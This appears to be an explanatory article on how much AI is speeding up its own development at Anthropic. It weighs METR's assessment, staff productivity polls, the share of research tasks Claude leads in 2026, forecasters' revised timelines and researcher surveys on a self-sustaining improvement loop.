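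Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

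Like the metrics in Epoch AI's study, the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought.

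Even accurate answers wouldn't imply a twelvefold speed-up for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research would go only 1.85 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula.

People may also use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a study of AI use at work, METR (2026) gives this as one reason why estimates of speed probably overstate the value AI adds. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has become ten times as fast at making charts, but the extra nine may be worth very little.

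Measured time savings have been much smaller than people's impressions suggest, though the measurements come from other kinds of work. In trials with open-source software developers, METR (2026) found that AI tools available in early 2025 increased task time by 19%. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, AI seemed to reduce their task time by 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was only 4%. These results probably understate the gain from late-2025 tools, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were more likely to be missing from the experiment.

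### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure who does the work. Globaia describes how the company divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. These are the shares of the work it led in 2026:

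| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

Claude helped produce the ratings, which matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. By comparison, two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

The share of work delegated to Claude rose very quickly, but it does not measure how much faster research became. Even if that 26% of the work took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if everything else went on as before. A twofold speed-up would have to come largely from tasks where people and Claude work together, and by August Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. This fits METR's finding that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

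No task was fully automated. In a separate list of 62 research tasks at leading laboratories, Epoch AI judged that AI already took the lead in writing code and launching training runs, but that people still decided what to work on and how to allocate computing power. Those decisions will become the bottleneck if they can't be handed over to AI, but if AI gets good at them too, there may be little left to slow the loop down.

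### A single step or a loop

A twofold speed-up in research doesn't by itself show that a self-sustaining loop is running, because in such a loop the pace would keep rising. If a new model doubled the pace of research but later models added nothing further, progress would be twice as fast as before but steady.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much AI progress 2027 would bring. According to Globaia, the year would bring roughly two years' worth at the old rate if the October pace continued. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years' worth, with some chance of much more. The newsletter *Scheme* notes that METR's data fit both possibilities and that one larger training run could explain part of the rise. It forecasts superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027 if AI's real contribution is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

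The forecasters' views have changed a lot. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they pushed back their date for the full automation of coding by about three to five years, largely because they now expected less help from AI before then. In August 2026, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress put the chance of a pace as fast as METR later reported below 4%. By 10 November, all six expected an AI system in 2027 that could match the best human researchers' judgment and do all of their coding. Such a large change within a year shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, and its main new input was METR's judgment of one company.

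METR saw no clear sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

A further hint comes from Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists with an ECI score of 174 in November 2026. Extending Epoch AI's September trend line gives a record of about 168 by then, with 174 near the top of the range. Epoch AI has since recalculated the index, so the comparison is rough, but the score looks like a bigger surprise relative to the industry's trend than either Mythos or Astra was. One release isn't enough to tell whether this is a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. If the loop is sustaining itself, the next few releases should score above even a trend line drawn at the new pace.

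### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has put the feedback argument to researchers directly. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. They described a future in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, so that improvements in AI speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within five years, the argument went, this could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. They asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

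| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |

The survey had 352 respondents, not all of whom received this question. A 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents found a broadly similar spread of opinion.

The question covered technology as a whole, which depends on factories and laboratory work as well as software. A researcher could therefore reject the argument and still expect AI itself to improve explosively. The question was also only about what would happen once AI did nearly all the research, so the answers are weak evidence about how soon that might be or whether a jump would come first. Both surveys took place before anyone had measured AI's effect on the pace of its own development.
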